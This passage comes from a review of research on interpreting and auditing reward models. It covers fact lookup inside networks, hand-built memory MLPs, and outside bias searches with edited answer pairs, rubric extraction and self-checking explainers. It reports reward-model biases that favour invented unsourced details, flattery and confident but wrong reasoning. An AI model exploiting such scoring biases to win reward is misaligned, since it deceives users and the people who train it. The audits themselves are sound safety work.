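Some of the apparent conflict between these findings arises because the studies measured different things. A layer can contribute a lot to the answer by amplifying a fact that the network retrieved earlier. Google DeepMind found this in Pythia, where MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 had large effects on the predicted sport even though the probe could already decode it by layer 6. Measuring each layer's contribution to the answer would therefore tend to place the lookup too late in the network. Given the disagreement, it is still unwise to assume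 that a lookup found in one model sits in the same place in another.

### The argument that there is nothing to find

After failing to explain the stack, the researchers at Google DeepMind asked whether they should have expected to succeed. They distinguished tasks where general rules help from pure memorisation, where known cases help with a new one only by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

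Researchers usually explain a network by finding intermediate steps that stand for something general. An image classifier might detect edges, combine them into shapes, and use the shapes to recognise a digit. A pure memorisation task has no useful general properties, because any such property would help with new cases and the task would no longer be pure memorisation.

An intermediate step in such a task can therefore represent one of two things. It may be a general property that doesn't determine the answer, such as the first name being George. Or it may be an arbitrary mixture of individual cases. A neuron whose activity is 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge computes

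$$3 \times \text{is\_LeBron\_James} + 1 \times \text{is\_Aaron\_Judge} + \dots$$

with another term for every other name. This describes the neuron exactly but is just a table of its values. The network's output is a sum of such tables, and training has adjusted them until the right answer comes out on top for each name. On this argument, the only complete explanation of the lookup is a list of its inputs and outputs.

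The argument is sound but limited, and it depends heavily on the definition of pure memorisation. It shows that the steps cannot correspond to useful general properties of the names, but not that the network stores the facts in a disorderly way. A library can shelve unrelated books by a simple system, and anyone who knows the system can find any of them. The researchers recognised this possibility and suggested, for example, that each neuron might produce a weak, independent prediction and that the network might add these predictions up. But each such idea they ruled out had many close variants that they had not ruled out.

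How much of a model's knowledge is arbitrary also matters. Even the athletes' sports were not entirely arbitrary, because some surnames point to a sport and a name's cultural origin may give a hint. The researchers describe an intermediate kind of task, memorisation with rules of thumb. To form an English plural, a model can usually add an "s" but has to memorise exceptions such as "children". In such tasks, one can reasonably look for the rule inside the network, even if the exceptions stay unreadable.

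Much of the knowledge that a reward model needs probably combines general patterns with facts about particular cases. Judging whether a source is reliable depends partly on general signs, such as whether it is a national statistics office or an anonymous forum, and partly on knowing particular cases, such as a respectable-looking journal that publishes anything for a fee. The argument from memorisation applies to the journal but has little bearing on the general signs.

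*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026), a philosophical paper, contrasts the link from Michael Jordan to basketball with the link from "bachelor" to "unmarried". Jordan could have played another sport, but a bachelor is unmarried by definition. Beckmann suggests that networks can retrieve both kinds of association through the same operation, in which an active feature triggers whatever the weights have attached to it. If so, conceptual knowledge would not necessarily be easier to trace than facts. But in Beckmann's deliberately idealised example, a single MLP layer recognises "Michael Jordan" and supplies his sport, which is close to the one-step lookup that the Pythia tests gave evidence against.

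### Order in the storage of random facts

A direct test of the argument is to train a network on randomly generated facts and see whether it stores them in an orderly way. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) did this with one-layer transformers in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They invented 4,096 subjects and between 2 and 16 relations, such as birthplace or occupation, and assigned every answer at random.

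The trained networks were quite orderly. Each subject's list of numbers was roughly the sum of the codes for all its answers, one for each relation. The MLP then selected the code for the relation in the question, such as occupation.

To confirm this, the researchers froze a trained MLP and invented a new set of facts. For each subject, they calculated a new list of numbers that encoded the new answers in the same format. Without further training, the MLP answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly, which it could not have done if it had memorised the old facts. The errors were also consistent with this explanation. When the researchers made the networks too small to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the mistakes were answers about the right subject but the wrong relation.

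So facts can be arbitrary while the method of storing them is regular and readable. An earlier paper, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), found similar order in networks that had memorised the links of a graph. Points on the same path ended up with similar internal numbers, even though storing each link separately would have been enough.

This weakens the claim that memorisation leaves no structure at all, but it doesn't explain the step that Google DeepMind couldn't work out. In the experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, every subject was a single token with its own list of numbers. Training could write the answers straight into that list, so the arbitrary part of the task was stored in a table at the network's input. "Michael Jordan" is two tokens, each of which also appears in other people's names. Pythia has no ready-made entry for him and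 has to compute one in its early layers, and nobody has explained how it does this lookup.

The evidence from full-sized models concerns the result of that computation. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five language models to predict the output code for an answer from the internal numbers at the end of a subject's name. On a public set of facts from Wikipedia, probes on the best layers gave the right answer 53% to 55% of the time in the three models tested on it, against 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The models therefore hold many facts in a simple format by the middle or later layers. Ravfogel and colleagues note that this evidence is only correlational, whereas they could intervene on the mechanism in the small networks.

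### Lookups written by hand

Researchers can also show that they understand a lookup by building one. They calculate an MLP's weights from a list of facts instead of training it, then compare the result with a trained network of the same size.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, treat facts as pairs of keys and values, such as a country and its capital, each represented by a list of numbers. The first part of their MLP turns each key into a short code for the right value, and the second part expands the code to full length. Their MLP needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the previous design, and the number of facts it could store grew with its size at the same rate as in trained MLPs. In a one-layer transformer, they could replace the whole MLP with one holding different facts, and the model gave the new answers while its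 error on unrelated text rose by only about 3%.

In July 2026, Garcia and colleagues described a simpler construction based on an old model of associative memory. For every fact j, the memory combines the key k_j with the value v_j, and it adds all these combinations together in one grid of weights. When a query k_i arrives, the output is

$$(k_i \cdot k_i)\,v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\,v_j$$

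The first term is the correct answer, and the rest is interference from other facts, which grows with the similarity between their keys and the query. If the key for LeBron James has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.3 to the key for a baseball player, the memory returns basketball at full strength with baseball mixed in at 0.3. Garcia and colleagues' MLP multiplies pairs of weighted sums, which roughly squares each similarity, so the interference falls to 0.09. They proved that this design stores facts at the best possible rate as the network grows, at least when keys and values are evenly spread out.

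They also proved that, under a mild mathematical condition, any MLP can be rewritten exactly as a memory of this kind. However, the rewritten version measures similarity using the MLP's own neurons. For the Pythia stack, it would express the output for Michael Jordan as a weighted mixture of outputs for stored names, without explaining what makes two names similar to the network, which is what people would need to understand.

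A public challenge in 2026 set a task closer to the athlete problem. The input is a pair of tokens, like a first name and a surname, and the output is a random label. Participants must write the weights of a small network without gradient descent (the standard training method) or any other general-purpose optimiser. The organisers reason that anyone who understood how trained networks store such pairs could build an equally good network by hand.

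Their own attempt assigns each label a set of neurons and chooses weights so that all of these neurons are silent whenever that label is correct. Each active neuron lowers the score of every label it is assigned to, so a wrong label is penalized if at least one of its neurons is active, while the correct label is not penalized. When 90% accuracy is enough, the number of facts this network can hold grows almost as fast with network size as it does in trained networks, but is about 9.7 times smaller. When every answer must be right, the gap is wider and grows with network size. Training the output weights while keeping the hand-written input weights reduced the gap to a factor of about 3.5.

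The organisers expected Dugan and colleagues' design to do better on this task, but doubted that ordinary training would produce it. The same doubt applies to all the hand-built networks. They prove that an MLP can store facts efficiently by a method people understand, which makes it less plausible that efficient storage has to be unreadable, but they don't show that Pythia or any other trained language model uses such a method.

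### Neurons for single people and places

The most direct challenge to the pessimistic view comes from a full-sized model. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to one person, place or other named thing. For each of 200 well-known names, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama", and picked the neuron that was most strongly and consistently active on the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of its 28 layers.

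The researchers then reversed the sign of a neuron's activity and amplified it to see whether the model lost its knowledge. When they did this to the Obama neuron, a measure of how well the model recalled facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at almost 1.0. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind.

The researchers also tried to supply the knowledge artificially. They replaced the name in a question with an X, gave the X the average of the model's internal representations of many names, and switched on one neuron linked to the person. On questions the model could answer with the real name, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they switched on a neuron linked to someone else. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each name, which may make the result look better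 than a fixed strength would.

The same neuron responded to misspellings of Obama's name, and another responded to Paris in several languages. These neurons seem to identify who or what the text is about, and other parts of the network then supply the facts. This is hard to reconcile with the Pythia study, in which different facts about Michael Jordan depended on mostly different neurons. The studies used different models and different interventions, and reversing and amplifying a neuron is far more drastic than disabling it. Nobody has yet established which of these differences explains the discrepancy.

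The finding was much weaker in most of the other models that Yona and colleagues tried, and it was clearest for famous names. Only 26 of the 48 people on their list had a neuron that passed the test. Some neurons also served more than one name, such as the one for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. A neuron labelled "Obama" is still an entry in a lookup table, and Google DeepMind's argument is compatible with readable entries, as some in this model individually appear to be. Researchers have yet to explain how the neuron recognises the name and how later layers turn its signal into a spouse or a birthplace.

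### Taking the weights apart

Google DeepMind worked with whole neurons, and the lookup might be easier to read in other units. Several groups now split a network's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original, chosen so that the network uses only a few of them on each input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* did this for GPT-2 small and found two pieces that responded to parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one that responded to "Woods". Suppressing them made the model much less likely to name the right sport. But these were only two athletes, and "Kobe" alone suggests basketball, so the examples don't test how a model combines two common names that mean little separately.

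In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split an entire language model with 67 million weights into pieces. Many of the pieces had clear roles, and the researchers traced how they worked together to choose "his" or "her" and to close brackets. They also changed how the model predicted emoticons by editing one piece by hand. They stress that their explanations are incomplete, because they have not yet worked out how the pieces interact inside the MLP neurons. In the athlete problem, the model has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan" inside those neurons.

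They also describe how a method like theirs could go wrong by inventing a separate piece for every input, each of which reproduced the right output. The result would be a giant lookup table that fit the data perfectly but revealed nothing about the network. To prevent this, they require that removing unneeded pieces, in any combination, leaves the output nearly unchanged. Their decomposition met this requirement only partly, since a sufficiently thorough search still found combinations whose removal changed the output too much. The safeguard may be harder to apply to arbitrary facts, because a lookup table could be the correct description of how the network stores them.

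Size is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model as large as many reward models, and recovered the mechanism for a well-studied grammatical task, working out which of two people in a sentence received something. The athlete lookup would be a natural next test. Explaining how such a model combines two ordinary names would be the strongest evidence yet against the pessimistic view.

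### From text generators to reward models

A reward model built from Pythia would start with the same five layers and 50,000 neurons. Whether it kept the same lookup would depend on how much reward training changed them. Some indirect evidence suggests that such changes are small. Yona and colleagues found nearly the same neurons for the same names in a version of Qwen2.5-7B further trained to follow instructions. Sun and colleagues found that autoencoders made for the original language models still worked well up to layer 9 in the 8-billion-weight reward models they studied. In Llama-3-8B, probes for an athlete's sport improve most before layer 9.

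The later steps are less likely to carry over unchanged to a reward model. In Pythia, the head in layer 16 passed the sport on so that the model could predict the next word. A reward model reads an answer that already names a sport, so it has to compare "baseball" with what it has stored about James and lower the score if the two don't match. None of the experiments on athletes, invented facts or single-name neurons examined that comparison.

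## The view that testing from outside is enough

Some researchers think an auditor can learn enough about what a reward model rewards by editing an answer and scoring it again. If the scores consistently favour the right sport for LeBron James and other athletes, then on this view the auditor doesn't need to know which layers supplied the facts.

A reward model's internals can affect the trained model only by changing a score. Outside tests need no access to the weights, and they work on judge models as well as on single-number scorers. Even researchers who study the internals depend on outside tests. Fein and colleagues measured biases by comparing scores, then removed those biases by editing internal numbers.

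Testing from outside is hard to do thoroughly because nobody can score every possible answer. An auditor has to choose which edits to try, and each edit has to change what the auditor intended and little else.

### Measuring a preference with edited answers

To test whether a reward model favors an attribute such as length, auditors compare its scores for counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that attribute. A language model usually does the rewriting. Comparing ordinary answers is not a good test, because long ones may score higher for containing more information, which a developer would be happy to reward.

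Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, build a definition of bias on such pairs. An attribute A is any feature of a text that someone can describe in words, such as "ends with a summary". For each prompt x from a set U, they take a version of an answer that has the attribute, y₁, and a version that lacks it, y₀. The strength of the reward model's preference is the average difference in score r:

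$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim U}\left[\, r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0) \,\right]$$

A reward model should prefer some attributes, such as accuracy, so a positive R(A) alone does not show a bias. Wang and colleagues also show the same pairs to a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the attribute, with a tie counting as half. The attribute is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. Suppose adding the attribute changes the score by +2.0, +0.5 and −1.0 on three prompts, and the judge prefers the edited version once and the original twice. Then R(A) is 0.5 and J(A) is 0.33, so the attribute counts as a bias, although three prompts would be far too few to establish it.

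They first tried the method on formatting, using Skywork-V2-8B, an openly available reward model built on Llama 3.1 that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. On a broad mixture of prompts, bold text raised the score by 0.39 on average, emojis lowered it by 2.20, and lists made almost no difference. On requests for how-to guides, however, lists raised the score by 2.30. An average over all kinds of prompt can therefore hide a strong preference that appears in only one kind.

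### Length, flattery and vagueness

A test can use people in place of the judge. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features common in text from language models: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs in which one version exaggerated the feature, and asked three people to choose between the versions. They compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference pairs from Skywork.

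Rewriting an answer to change one feature can change others too. A language model that makes an answer vaguer may also smooth an awkward sentence, and the reward model may respond to that instead. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the exaggerated version to remove the feature. They compared these two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both had passed through the same rewriter, so any general polish should appear in both and cancel out. The correction is incomplete if the two steps have different side effects, for example if lengthening an answer adds a fact that shortening it leaves in place.

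For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. For lists, which the models favored about as much as people did, the preferences differed on only about 15% of pairs.

On flattery, the reward models disagreed with the majority on about 41% of individual pairs, although they chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did overall. They were evidently choosing flattery in different cases from people. Someone who compared only averages like R(A) would miss this and could conclude that the models had no problem with flattery.

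Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one of the two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a slight preference that the reward models seem to have turned into a strong one. Across the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

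The researchers then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the worse answer had the exaggerated feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. For flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the training reduced a preference that was already weaker than people's. A developer who had measured only the average preference for flattery could have mistaken this change for an improvement.

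### Changes that should make no difference

Edits can also show whether a correct preference holds after a change that shouldn't affect it. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) started from pairs in which one answer was better and altered them in ten ways in *Reward Auditor*. Five changes were to the prompt, such as adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link at the end. The other five were to the answers, and included synonyms, headings and lists, and translation into another language.

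Counting only reversed preferences would miss some of the damage. If an alteration reduces the gap between two scores from 1.5 to 1.0, the reward model still picks the right answer, but its confidence under the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 82% to 73%. Zang and colleagues recorded the change in confidence for every pair and tested whether the average fall could be due to chance.

If an alteration had no systematic effect, confidence on each pair would be as likely to rise as to fall. To test this, the researchers randomly flipped the signs of the recorded changes, recalculated the result, and repeated the process many times. If these random results rarely show a fall as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it. Running ten such tests on one model raises the risk of false alarms, so they also adjusted the threshold for significance.

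Zang and colleagues audited 26 models, including some judges. On ordinary chat, substituting synonyms and translating the text hurt performance most. They write that 21 of the 26 models failed under both prompt alterations and answer alterations, but their detailed results show significant losses under both for only 15 models, and under at least one for 22. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

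These tests show that a weakness is systematic, which a few striking examples cannot do. But a less confident choice may still be right, so a drop in confidence doesn't prove that the model chose wrongly. Synonyms can also change the meaning of an answer, and then some loss of confidence would be reasonable.

### Searching for biases nobody has named

All these tests start from a list that someone wrote in advance. Wang and colleagues wanted to find biases that nobody had thought to test, so they automated both guessing what the biases might be and measuring them.

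They wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and questions about the AI's own consciousness, and had language models generate many prompts for each. They searched each topic separately because preferences can differ between topics. Six openly available language models then answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers.

In the first step of the search, another language model reads several scored answers to one prompt and proposes attributes that distinguish them. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores, so that the answers the reward model scored highest appear to be the worst, and ask the proposing model what the low-scoring answers have in common. This encourages it to look for faults in answers that actually scored well. They also don't tell it that they are looking for reward model biases, since it might then repeat the well-known ones.

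After merging similar proposals, the search keeps up to 64 attributes and begins a series of rounds:

1. A language model rewrites sampled answers to add each attribute, changing as little else as possible.
2. The reward model and the judge assess the resulting pairs, which gives R(A) and J(A).
3. The search drops the weakest candidates and keeps those that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge.
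4. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, and these join the next round.

After five rounds, about ten candidates remain for each topic. Wang and colleagues test them on new prompts, this time with rewriters from three companies, and use a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of candidates. They then read the candidates that pass, merge duplicates and discard any that people would not object to. Finally, they test the rest on prompts that no earlier stage has used.

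### What the search found

The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In the final test, 10 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows six of them, with the range of results across the three rewriters.

| Topic | Attribute added to the answer | Average change in score | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
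| Made-up events | A quotation from a named official, without a source | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| The AI's consciousness | A claim to learn continuously | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11% to 12% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | +0.24 to +1.05 | 9% to 36% |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17% to 26% |
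| Unethical requests | Common mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21% to 57% |

Some of the other candidates failed only because the judge did not count them as flaws. For example, ending an answer to a programming question with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9, but the judge showed no preference for or against it.

The preference for triple spaces surprised Wang and colleagues most. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typing error, so the proposer suggested "minor spelling or typographical errors" as an attribute. Such errors lowered the reward model's score, and the first variation, repeated words, lowered it more. The next variation, extra spacing, raised the score by 0.91 and led to triple spaces. None of the original answers contained triple spaces, so a search that only compared existing answers would not have found the preference.

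Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The spaces raised the average score on 13, by as much as 2.37 for conspiracy theories, and lowered it on seven, by as much as 3.68 for workplace emails. They mostly helped in conversational answers, but the researchers found no rule that covers every topic. An auditor testing from outside can measure the effect on each topic, but cannot reliably predict the effect on a new topic without knowing the cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who study the internals investigate such oddities.

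The finding about invented details matters more in practice. The prompts asked about plausible events that never happened, such as a secret change to a video game. The search had found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with unsourced quotations. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader pattern, so they wrote an attribute by hand for specific but false details about the event that were not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, while the judge preferred the version with them only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 means a predicted 93% chance that a person would prefer the answer with the invented details.

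The broader description came from a person who read the results. An automated search can find a true but narrow description of a bias. A developer who corrected only what that description covers might leave most of the bias in place.

### How far to trust the rewrites

Wang and colleagues did not use the double rewrite. To save money, they compared the edited answer with the original for most attributes. They relied instead on the three rewriters, reasoning that a side effect peculiar to one would not appear with the others. They counted a bias as confirmed if it appeared with at least two of the three.

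They also checked the rewrites directly. A language model graded the pairs from 1 to 10 on whether they differed only in the intended attribute, and gave at least 95% of each rewriter's pairs a 9 or 10. In another check, a language model saw pairs without the description and guessed what had changed. Its guess meant essentially the same thing as the real attribute about 93% of the time.

Even so, agreement between rewriters can't rule out a side effect of adding the attribute itself. Many of the original answers were bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." Adding advice about mental health makes such an answer several times longer and less abrupt. The reward model may be rewarding the length or the softer tone, in which case almost any polite sentence might have had the same effect. This could be tested by adding a different sentence of the same length.

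The results also sometimes varied between rewriters. One rejected candidate bias was a preference for long paragraphs in lists of ideas for TikTok videos. The score changed by +6.37 with one rewriter, +0.27 with another and +0.99 with the third, so an auditor who had used only the first would have reported a large bias.

### How far to trust the judge

The definition of bias also depends on the judge. If the judge has the same fault as the reward model, J(A) will be above 0.5 and the search will discard the attribute. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three language models used as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred flattering answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A search that relied on such a judge could easily miss a reward model's bias toward flattery.

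Those judges are now old, and Wang and colleagues used a later one, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It usually marked answers down for telling conspiracy theorists that they were being responsible by staying vigilant. This suggests that it penalized at least one form of flattery, but one example is not enough to show that it penalized flattery in general.

A model judge can also reject something people would accept. Advice to seek help if a belief is causing distress may strike some readers as condescending and others as kind. Wang and colleagues used their own judgment to remove candidates that people would not mind. Votes from a panel of people, like those Bharadwaj and colleagues collected, would be better evidence, but an automated search tests far too many attributes for people to vote on them all. A reasonable compromise is to let a model judge the early rounds and ask people about the few attributes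 that remain.

### How much a search misses

No biases survived in 13 of the 20 topics. Skywork-V2-8B may have few biases there, or the search may have missed them. Wang and colleagues planted some biases to find out how easily the first step misses them.

They chose three attributes that a simple program can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. They then used one ordinary reward model to stand for both the reward model and the judge. When an answer had the planted attribute, they added a fixed amount to the reward model's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's. They also added random noise to represent everything else that affects a score.

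The proposer could suggest the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. It did much better when only some of the sampled answers had the attribute than when very few or almost all of them did. Wang and colleagues plot the success rate under these conditions but don't give the overall share of planted biases recovered. They ran each setting only ten times, so the individual rates are imprecise.

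The test is encouraging about obvious biases, but it covers only the first step. Lists and headings are also among the first things anyone would propose. The test included no planted bias connected with an unusual belief or a rare kind of source, which would be much harder to guess.

Later rounds can find attributes that the first step misses, as with the triple spaces. Wang and colleagues compared testing 320 candidates per topic all at once, spread over three rounds, and spread over five. Five rounds found the strongest and most varied biases, and a single round found the weakest. However, the team ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any results.

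There is little evidence on whether looking inside a reward model would find more than testing it from outside. In the comments on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs said the autoencoder method, as it then stood, was unlikely to uncover unknown biases across a large dataset, because it had not found all the features that affected the reward. Wang and colleagues also looked for undesirable sparse features that raised the reward. Their first attempts were less fruitful than the search from outside, though they think the approach deserves more work.

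### Summarising a reward model in a rubric

A list of biases covers only a reward model's faults, but a developer may also want a description of everything it rewards. Sodhi and colleagues tried to produce one with the rubrics described earlier, using a method called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization).

For each pair of answers, the reward model gives a probability p that the first is better, and a judge model with a rubric gives its own probability q. ARGO looks for the rubric that makes the average of the following quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as small as possible:

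$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the reward model gives 82% and the judge 80%, it is about 0.001. It rises to 0.11 if the judge gives 60%, and to 0.58 if the judge favours the other answer and gives 30%. A rubric therefore loses little on pairs where the judge is slightly less confident than the reward model, and a lot where the judge confidently makes the opposite choice.

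Sodhi and colleagues use reinforcement learning to search for the rubric. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics, and training favours those that bring the judge closest to the reward model on a set of pairs. The language model's next prompt also includes feedback on what worked in earlier attempts.

ARGO was applied to two reward models. One had learned from a general population similar to ChatGPT's users, and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. According to the rubrics, the first reward model rewarded answers that accepted the user's premise, took a confident tone and supplied something concrete, such as code or a list. It tended to penalise caution and refusals to guess. The second put more weight on accuracy and on following instructions exactly, and it penalised invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email.

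Sodhi and colleagues see a risk of flattery and hidden errors in the first set of preferences. The contrast between the two groups is harder to interpret because the groups also saw different prompts and answers, so some of the difference between the rubrics may come from what people asked about rather than what they valued.

ARGO also produced a rubric for a reward model that compared the appearance of web pages. The rubric ranked content, layout and typography above whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred the better-looking of two pages even though that page's buttons were broken.

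### What a rubric can leave out

The 76% agreement mentioned earlier is for the general population's reward model, on pairs that ARGO had not used in training. When Sodhi and colleagues trained rubrics on people's original choices instead, accuracy was about 64%. They suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices, which gives the rubric writer a clearer pattern to learn. But they don't say whether the 64% measures agreement with the reward model or with the people. If it was with the people, part of the gap may reflect how often people disagree with each other.

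Agreement of 76% shows that the rubric captures a good part of what the reward model does, but the 26-point lead over coin-flipping makes the result look more impressive than it is. The fair comparison is with a capable judge that has no rubric, which would also agree with the reward model fairly often because both usually prefer a good answer to a bad one.

The rubric can't show that a bias is absent. If a bias decides the outcome in 5% of pairs, leaving it out lowers the rubric's agreement with the reward model by at most five points, and the rubric already falls 24 points short of full agreement. The disagreements matter little if they are mostly pairs to which the reward model gave nearly equal scores, but if they are concentrated in medical questions, say, the rubric could be badly wrong about the cases a developer cares about most. ARGO learns one rubric for a whole domain, and Sodhi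 and colleagues accept that this can be too coarse when the domain is varied.

The overall agreement also does not confirm that the judge applies any particular line of the rubric. The judge might ignore the line about minor inaccuracies and still reach 76% by applying the others. Developers would need to test that line separately, for example by adding small errors to answers with concrete results and rescoring them.

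A further problem is that, during training, grades came to depend less on the readable text of the rubrics and more on the judge, which is another language model that nobody can fully interpret. Early rubrics for the experts' reward model had elaborate rules, such as a maximum grade for any answer that cited an invented source. Later ones dropped most of these rules and left the judge to weigh the criteria, and agreement rose.

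### Checking each explanation by editing

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of untested lines by checking every explanation separately. It explains the reward model's individual choices. A small language model, the explainer, receives two answers and a label showing which one the reward model scored higher. It then proposes reasons for the difference, such as "Provides a step-by-step explanation".

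To test each reason, a second language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scored answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scored answer, which should lower its score. A reason that passes both tests is much more convincing than one that merely sounds plausible.

He and colleagues also use the checks for training. The explainer first learns to imitate explanations from GPT-4o. It then proposes several reasons for each of 4,000 new pairs, and further training makes it favour those that pass both checks over those that don't. Once trained, it can explain a new pair without any editing.

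They compared it with GPT-4o and with a contrastive method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2024. The contrastive method edits the answers along a fixed list of attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and explains the reward model's preference by the edits that change it. This was an early use of counterfactual pairs on reward models, but its explanations are limited to the attributes on the list.

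On 300 new pairs scored by a reward model called FsfairX, the best explainer's reasons passed both checks 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for the contrastive method. The same explainer's rate was 32% before it was trained on check results. On two other reward models, the best explainers reached 41% and 45%, while GPT-4o reached 35% and 38%.

The checks are lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If every edit were as likely to raise a score as to lower it, about 25% of reasons would pass both checks by chance. This is only a rough guide, since the same assumption predicts a 50% pass rate on each single check, and the contrastive method's reasons passed less than 30% of the time. Still, it suggests that the best explainer's 48% pass rate is a modest success.

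Another result shows why the checks are necessary. He and colleagues gave a judge one reason at a time and asked which of the two answers fitted it better. With reasons from the best explainer for FsfairX, the judge picked the higher-scored answer 92% of the time. The reasons nearly always described a real difference between the answers, but about half failed when the researchers edited that difference, and a person reading the explanations could not have told which half to believe.

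Like other rewrites, these edits can change more than the behaviour they target. In one example, the question was why cattle can fly, and the reason given for the better answer's higher score was that it responded directly before giving any context. The rewriter added this behaviour to the weaker answer by opening it with "No—cattle cannot fly", and its score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the weaker answer had contained a muddled suggestion that cattle have wings, so the edit also made a clear correction, and the score may have risen because the answer became more accurate.

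He and colleagues tried to limit such effects by first identifying the phrases that showed the behaviour and asking the rewriter to work around them. This helped most with removal, where a judge's average grade for the edits rose from 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10.

The method can still expose troubling preferences. One prompt asked for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. The reward model gave 4.8 to a wrong answer that worked through several steps to reach 24, and 2.4 to another wrong answer that just stated 4 with 95% confidence. Adding step-by-step working to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing the working from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. In this case the model rewarded the appearance of reasoning, although the reasoning was wrong.

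To find biases, He and colleagues kept only reasons that passed both checks on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. From 50 pairs scored by a reward model with 7 billion weights, they identified six patterns, including padding, polished wording, needless repetition of the user's details and overconfident phrasing. They then trained the reward model on pairs in which the worse answer had one of these faults. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on identifying the biases.

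### Failures that nobody has to describe

Wang and colleagues' search, ARGO and RewardExplainer all depend on a proposer, a language model that puts a preference into words. If the reward model responds to a pattern that has no obvious description, the proposer is unlikely to suggest it. A stronger proposer would help, but it could still suggest only patterns it could put into words.

Some methods avoid this by searching among answers instead of descriptions. Christian and colleagues score every token in the vocabulary, which requires no hypothesis but works only for very short answers. For longer ones, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide the search for its own mistakes, so nobody has to specify the kind of mistake in advance. A language model writes an answer step by step, and the reward model's scores steer it towards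 an answer that the reward model will misjudge, such as a harmless and helpful answer that gets a low score.

The REFORM method then trains the reward model on a small number of these failures. On two public datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness, this improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average without reducing the quality of the reward model's ordinary judgements.

A description may therefore be unnecessary for repairing a reward model. Understanding the model takes more than a collection of misjudged answers, because someone still has to work out what the answers have in common. Wang and colleagues make this point about earlier adversarial searches, which found individual failures that were hard to turn into general statements about what a reward model scores highly.

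## The view that reward models should be built from named parts

Explanations of finished reward models, such as extracted rubrics, have so far captured only part of what those models reward. Some researchers would rather build a reward model whose score is a sum of named parts, such as helpfulness and safety, so that nobody has to work out an explanation afterwards.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the appeal of named parts with a reward model that favours long answers. If a developer could see that 40% of a score came from helpfulness and 60% from length, they would recognise the bias and could base the whole score on helpfulness. But this works only if the part called "helpfulness" responds to helpfulness and doesn't also reward length.

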